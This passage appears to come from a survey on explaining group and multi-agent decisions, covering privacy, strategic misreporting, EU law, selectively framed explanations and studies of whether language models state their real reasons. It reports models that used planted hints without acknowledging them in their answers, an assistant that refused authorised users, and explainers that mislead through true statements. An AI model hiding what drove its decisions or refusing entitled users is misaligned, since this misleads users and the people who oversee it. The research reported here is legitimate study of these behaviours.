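Simulations and two user studies suggest that ELVIRA balances people's gains and values better than earlier approaches, and that users are more satisfied with its explained recommendations. In the study that compared types of explanation, however, participants only imagined being in the photo and the software made up the other two people's preferences, so nobody saw their own preferences passed on to a friend.

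*PACCART* (2023) treats a user's privacy requirements as private information, which its agent can conceal to different degrees while it settles a conflict with other agents. The agent should also explain to its own user why it shared something about them. This idea deserves wider use, because most explanation methods consider only the person who asks. If the taxi service tells Bob about Alice's class, Alice has an interest in knowing that it did.

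### What group members mind

Different people object to different disclosures. *Factors Influencing Privacy Concern for Explanations of Group Recommendation* (Najafian, Delic and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 38 real groups of three. Half were close groups of equals, such as friends, and half were looser groups of unequal rank, such as staff with their manager. Participants imagined visiting Amsterdam, where an app recommended a cannabis café that one member of the group loved and the other two merely accepted.

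The app's explanation was designed to reveal private information. It named the person who loved the café, said that she was sad and wouldn't be talked out of going, and gave everyone's age and location, which for the other two was an LGBTQ+ bar. Participants then rated how much the explanation worried them.

People in looser groups were more concerned than people in close ones. In their comments, 16 of the 57 people in looser groups objected to disclosing sexual orientation, compared with 3 of the 57 in close groups. The person with the minority preference was also more concerned than the other two. Of the 38 people in that position, 13 objected to disclosing emotions, compared with 8 of the 76 in the majority. People who scored high on extraversion or agreeableness also worried more.

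The effect of being in the minority is hard to interpret because the explanation described only that person as sad and stubborn, which anyone might object to regardless of their taste in cafés. In another experiment, Najafian, Draws and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that being in the minority or having a particular personality affected how concerned people were. People worried more about disclosing emotions than locations, and pressure to convince the group affected their concern about emotions. Participants also liked being able to disclose only part of the information.

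Both experiments support asking people what the agent may disclose and to whom. Alice might let the taxi service tell strangers only that she has an appointment, but tell a colleague that she has a class. Inferring these preferences from her personality, as Najafian and colleagues suggest, would be risky because their two studies had conflicting results on whether personality matters. It would also require the agent to collect more private information about her.

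### Learning what to exaggerate

People also learn from explanations which claims get results. If Bob finds out that Alice got out first because of her 8 am class, he may enter an early appointment tomorrow whether or not he has one, and the taxi service can't easily check.

In the storage room example, Alice can use her calculation to work out how far she would have to exaggerate. Suppose the same people share the room again next month, and she claims that her bed is worth 5. If nothing else has changed, the solver stores it instead of Bob's, because 5 is more than 4. The reported total rises by 1, but the real total falls by 2. She could have claimed a huge value even without the explanation, but the exact figure matters more if everyone has a fixed number of points to divide among their belongings. Alice then knows that 5 points are enough for the bed, and she can use the rest on other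 things.

Mechanism design offers a partial answer. Suryanarayana and colleagues point out that self-interested people can't be relied on to tell the truth, so most mechanisms aim to be incentive-compatible, meaning that nobody does better by misreporting their preferences. In the strongest form, this holds whatever the others report, so learning their preferences gives nobody an advantage. For example, in some auctions the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $20 to Alice and she learns that Bob bid $40. She could win by bidding $41, but she would pay $40 for a painting worth $20 to her.

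People who share a storage room or a timetable usually don't pay each other, and without payments it is hard to keep them from gaining by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, every deterministic voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting, unless one voter decides everything. An operator can at least limit how much a misreport can change the result by using a bounded rating scale. In the scheduling study, even a participant who gave both chosen times a 7 and both preferred times a 1 could only tie the two schedules at 18 each. With an unlimited scale, one person could have decided both meetings.

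This risk is a reason to be careful with exact figures, but it's a weak reason to keep the rule itself secret. Regular users can learn from experience which claims work, and secrecy gives those who do an advantage over everyone else.

### What the law requires

In the EU, privacy is not automatically a reason to refuse an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, mainly those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision to refuse a loan can qualify, but one that adds five minutes to a taxi ride almost certainly doesn't.

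The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess their data. It could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

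The Court also ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court if the company objects that it contains trade secrets or other people's protected data. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not automatically deny access whenever a case involves a trade secret.

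This procedure suits decisions that affect several people, because someone can examine Alice's data on Bob's behalf without showing that data to him. The Court's suggestion about different data fits less well, because an answer based only on Bob's data would leave out Alice's timetable.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, for people affected by decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The systems covered include those for hiring, credit scoring, and allocating work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that divides tasks among employees might therefore be covered, but one for pooled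 taxis would not.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies, separate from those duties, so its date may not have changed. But it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to use before those rules take effect.

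### Reasons too vague to contest

The case for telling Bob more is that he can't dispute an explanation with almost no detail. Suppose the taxi service has an old timetable and Alice's class now starts at 9. If Bob is told only that the order of the stops was best overall, he has no way to suspect a mistake. Knowing that another passenger had to arrive by 8 would at least show him which fact to question.

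Errors can go uncorrected if users check only their own data. Alice can see that her timetable is out of date, but she has little reason to correct it because the mistake gets her dropped off first. Bob is delayed by the mistake but can't see her timetable, so someone else has to check it. If he disputes the ride, an employee of the service could ask Alice for her current timetable and tell him only whether the agent had the right time. That would be excessive for a five-minute delay, but reasonable if he has been late for work all month. For minor complaints, the service could check a random sample of appointments.

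An agent can often describe another person's reason in general terms. It could tell Bob that a passenger had a fixed appointment and would have lost 15 minutes, without mentioning her job. It should use the same wording for a class, a medical appointment and a court hearing. If it gave details only when a reason was harmless, users could infer from missing details that a reason was sensitive.

One fair condition would be that the agent counts a person's circumstances against others only if it may tell them about those circumstances in such general terms. Alice could keep her timetable entirely private, but the agent would then ignore it when ordering the stops. This would discourage false claims a little, and anyone who lost out could learn something about the reason.

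But the condition would be hardest on people with the most sensitive reasons. In the simulated workplace that Taraz and colleagues studied, two employees wanted to avoid a coworker because of repeated harassment. In a team of four, even saying that someone has a personal reason could expose them. In a case like this, someone both sides trust should examine the reason in confidence, and the agent should tell the others only that this has happened. The others would then have to accept a decision they can't fully check, but that seems better than forcing the two employees to choose between exposure and working with the person who harassed them.

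## Can users rely on an explainer whose interests differ from theirs?

If someone has to examine Alice's reasons in confidence, Bob needs to trust them, but he may not trust the taxi service. The service decides what to tell him, wants him to book again, and gains little from an explanation that helps him complain. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations from such a source are of very limited use.

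Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where both sides want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A developer looking for faults in her own program wants the most informative explanation she can get. A bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation that is hard to dispute, because the customer may use it to challenge the refusal. Bordt and colleagues say the bank can usually find one. A complicated program has no single true reason for a decision, so every method of explaining it depends on choices that nobody can prove right or wrong. The bank makes these choices without the customer seeing them.

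Bob's situation is somewhere in between. He and the service both want the ride to go smoothly. Their interests conflict mainly when the service has treated him badly, which is when he most needs the explanation.

### One ride, two main reasons

Suppose the service gives each passenger a score and drops off the one with the higher score first:

$$\text{score} = 4 \times \text{fare in dollars} + \text{minutes lost if dropped off second}$$

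Alice pays $30 and would lose 15 minutes, so she scores 135. Bob pays $25 and would lose 5 minutes, so he scores 105. Bob asks whether Alice's fare or her delay did more to put her first.

LIME and SHAP, the two standard methods for answering such questions, can give different answers. LIME measures how much the score changes when an input changes slightly, while SHAP compares Alice with a reference group that somebody has to choose. The averages below are invented.

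| Method | Contribution of the fare | Contribution of the delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 points per dollar | 1 point per minute | Fare |
| SHAP, compared with all passengers (average $28 and 5 minutes) | 4 × 2 = 8 points | 10 points | Delay |
| SHAP, compared with passengers on short trips (average $20 and 5 minutes) | 4 × 10 = 40 points | 10 points | Fare |

All of these figures are correct, but even the LIME result depends on a choice to treat a dollar and a minute as steps of the same size. A service that would rather not mention fares could use the second row and truthfully tell Bob that, according to a standard method, the delay was the main reason. Bob would need the formula to see what was missing, which would make both methods unnecessary for him.

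With real programs, an explainer has even more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about one person's income and got markedly different results. In a credit risk dataset, they found more than 100 changes for each applicant that would have reversed the decision, and a bank could mention any of them. They also trained two kinds of program on diabetes data. The two made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions for a patient matched. In another test, the SHAP explanations of an accurate breast cancer classifier were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

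The argument concerns explanations added afterwards to programs too complex to read. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of it won't apply to simpler models that people can inspect directly. It also seems weaker for CMAoE, which reruns the solver that made the decision. But the developer's choice of weights still affects which comparison Alice hears.

### True statements from an interested party

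The argument also applies to agents that choose among true explanations to make people more accepting of decisions. Without needing any false statements, the ridesharing agent AXIS left out the price of public transport, and the program that explained the cereal vote contained reasons for two different winners.

An explainer can leave out information without anyone deciding to hide it. If a model learns to pick the explanations that passengers find most satisfying, and passengers complain more after reading about fares, it will leave fares out, even if the service's managers never asked for this.

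The perfectly rational passengers in the model by Zar and colleagues treat silence as bad news because they know that the agent has a price to disclose. Bob can't protect himself this way. He doesn't know that the service calculates a score, so he can't draw any conclusion from its silence about how the score works.

Repeated dealings might help. Bordt and colleagues point out that an explainer has a reason to be accurate if it will deal with the same person again and that person can test what it says. Bob meets the first condition because he takes the taxi every morning, but he has no way to test the explanations.

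### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision, whether or not it matches what produced the decision. Researchers often test for a match by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions using it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the wrong answer was right. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

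Models acknowledged using the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not reliably better. It also varied by hint. It was 79.4% for an answer key obtained through unauthorised access, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. A different way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so these percentages are rough.

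The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers. A cruder count based on keywords found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of these references. However, Young asked the models only to pick an answer, so they might have disclosed more if a user had asked why they chose it.

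Some researchers dispute what such tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single run is weak evidence of what influenced the answer. The paper still expresses doubt that models' explanations come from genuine introspection. Both arguments are good reasons not to take a figure like 69.7% too literally. But if fares decided the order of the stops, an explanation that leaves out fares is inadequate for Bob, even if it is faithful in some looser sense.

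Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes this as the test of faithfulness and argues that models' explanations do help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they improved predictions by both people and language models, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the similar cases. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which the model states what change to the input would alter its answer and the researchers then make that change. If an agent told Bob that he would have got out first had Alice's class started at 9, an auditor could change the start time and rerun the agent to check.

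These results are compatible because explanations can be informative on average and still omit particular influences. In Young's tests, models were less open about deferring to an expert than about breaking a rule. If the same is true in offices, an assistant that favours a manager's request because of her rank might well give another reason, though nobody has tested this.

In the July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommend monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They warn that this will miss some misbehaviour and that future training methods could make the reasoning less informative, so they want developers to use monitoring alongside other safeguards.

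### Which rule did the model use?

When a language model decides for a group, its explanation should at least name the rule it used. Waterschoot and colleagues gave four small models 1,500 invented groups of four people who had each rated 25, 50 or 75 items. The models had to recommend ten items and explain how they chose them. The researchers then compared each list with the lists that four known rules would produce.

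Three of the models produced lists closest to ranking items by total rating. The fourth, Gemma, was generally closest to "most pleasure", which picks the items with the highest rating from any one person. The explanations mostly mentioned averages, which give the same ranking as totals here because everyone had rated every item. The explanations therefore roughly fit the first three models' lists but fit Gemma's less well. With 25 items, 74% of Gemma's explanations mentioned averages, yet its lists scored 0.95 for similarity to "most pleasure" and 0.91 for similarity to the highest total. The gap between those scores is small, and it disappeared with 75 items.

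The other claims in the explanations are harder to check. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral's cited diversity as a consideration, although the items had numbers instead of names and the model had no information about them except their ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues think the models may actually have mixed several criteria, which could explain why their lists matched the known rules less closely as the number of items grew. If so, no explanation that stated a simple rule would have been accurate.

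Newer models are better at following a rule but still don't settle on one by themselves. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), the same researchers told models exactly which rule to apply, and the models' performance depended on how complex the group was. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave two rules to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in an easier task with two users and five options. The three models made no mistakes in 1,500 trials.

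Du's main question was what the models do when nobody specifies a rule. In one case, the two users gave these ratings:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

When the user let the model decide how to combine the ratings, GPT and Qwen chose C because it had the highest total. Claude chose D because it left the less satisfied person better off than any other option would. Each explanation matched the choice, but the first user, who rated C at 1 and D at 4, could reasonably want to know that another sensible rule favoured D.

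Du tested each model on 1,200 sets of ratings where the two rules disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended an option straight away in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask if reasonable approaches led to different choices, the models almost never made a recommendation. Instead, they set out the alternatives and asked which approach to use. Operators could include this instruction by default, but an assistant that asked about every minor decision would soon annoy users.

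Repeating an identical prompt also changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. An explanation that the model maximised the total may be correct for one choice, but users shouldn't assume that the model will do the same next time. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only short exchanges with numerical ratings, so its findings may not hold for messier group decisions.

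### When users give conflicting instructions

People who share an assistant also give it instructions, and some have more authority than others. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues tests three such situations. In the first, users make conflicting requests, and the assistant must choose which to follow and then carry them out. For example, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new model, while an engineer wants to continue it. In the second, the assistant guards confidential information, such as salaries, and should answer only authorised users, even when others lie about their authority. In the third, it arranges a meeting among people who may not mention all their commitments at first.

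These are the scores, out of 100, for four of the stronger models:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

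The best models mostly recognise whose instructions take priority, but they are less reliable when users disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. It protected information almost perfectly, but partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but leaked more as conversations continued, with its privacy score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Even the best model failed to arrange a valid meeting in a fifth of cases. Some models assumed people were free without asking them.

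The benchmark used simulated users and didn't examine how the models explained their decisions to the people they turned down. But an assistant that loses track of who said what can hardly give those people an accurate reason. Yang and colleagues recommend checking users' permissions outside the model and letting people contest an assistant's decisions. They also warn that an assistant that simply follows seniority could reinforce existing power inequalities.

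### What assistants owe to operators and users

In many products, the most important conflict is between the user and the operator, the company that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions. Users may not notice this conflict. Jang and Sundar argue that people who see an agent as merely carrying out their goals are less likely to scrutinise what it does. Two AI developers have published rules for such conflicts.

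Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests. An operator can limit Claude to certain subjects, give it a different name and personality, or have it keep its instructions confidential. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It also shouldn't claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. The constitution's definition of deception includes false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through technically true statements or selective framing.

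This is much stricter than requiring every statement to be true. If a taxi company told Claude to mention only Alice's delay so that Bob wouldn't suspect fares mattered, Claude should refuse. It could instead decline to discuss how the company orders the stops, and Bob would at least know he hadn't received an answer.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec generally give instructions from developers, their term for operators, priority over those from users. By default, an assistant shouldn't make false statements or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It may keep confidential instructions private but shouldn't lie about them. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI treats honesty as a default that a developer can partly override, for example by having the assistant play a human character.

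Both sets of rules would therefore count some omissions as deceptive. But Alice's fare may also be private, and the rules give little guidance on how to explain a decision to one user when the reason concerns another. Anthropic's constitution mostly lets the operator decide who has authority over what when users conflict.

Such rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models don't always comply. The rules also can't make up for information the operator leaves out. If the taxi company's dispatch program decides the order of the stops and passes only the delays to the assistant, the assistant can mislead Bob even if it follows the rules.

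### Rules, tests and appeals

Fixing the method before the decision limits the explainer's freedom. The taxi service could publish its scoring formula, or at least commit to one explanation method and one reference group for every ride. It might still pick a method that suits it, but it could no longer switch methods whenever that helped its case. Some operators, such as Aarau and Spliddit, already publish their decision rules, but operators that publicly commit to an explanation method are hard to find.

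Another safeguard is to let users check the agent's reasons by redoing the calculation. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) considers it essential that users can easily verify what an agent does. Sometimes this takes very little information. A housemate can check that a rent division is envy-free for her by comparing her own values for the rooms with their prices, without learning anyone else's values. Bob can't do the same for his ride, because he would need to know Alice's fare and delay.

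An auditor could do it for him. Bordt and colleagues advise that examiners who can run cases through a program should ignore the operator's explanations and design their own tests. In the taxi example, the choice of test matters. If the auditor gives both passengers a fare of $25, Alice still gets out first, by 115 points to 105, so fares seem irrelevant. If the auditor instead swaps the original fares, Bob gets out first, by 125 points to 115, which shows that fares can change the decision. For an agent based on a language model, the auditor would also have to repeat each test many times, since the same prompt can produce different decisions, which is another reason to let a conventional program make the decision.

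Audits of this kind are possible but far from routine. EU courts and data protection authorities can examine information a company withholds, but only in cases the law covers. Passengers generally can't ask anyone to rerun a taxi service's dispatch program.

The remaining safeguard is an appeal to a person. The GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision, but mainly for the same kinds of automated decision as its right to an explanation. Bob's ride almost certainly isn't covered, so he depends on whatever complaints procedure the service offers. For his appeal to be much use, the employee who handles it needs to see the scores and the facts behind them, and to have the authority to change the result. An employee who sees only the message Bob received can't judge any better than he can whether it left something out.
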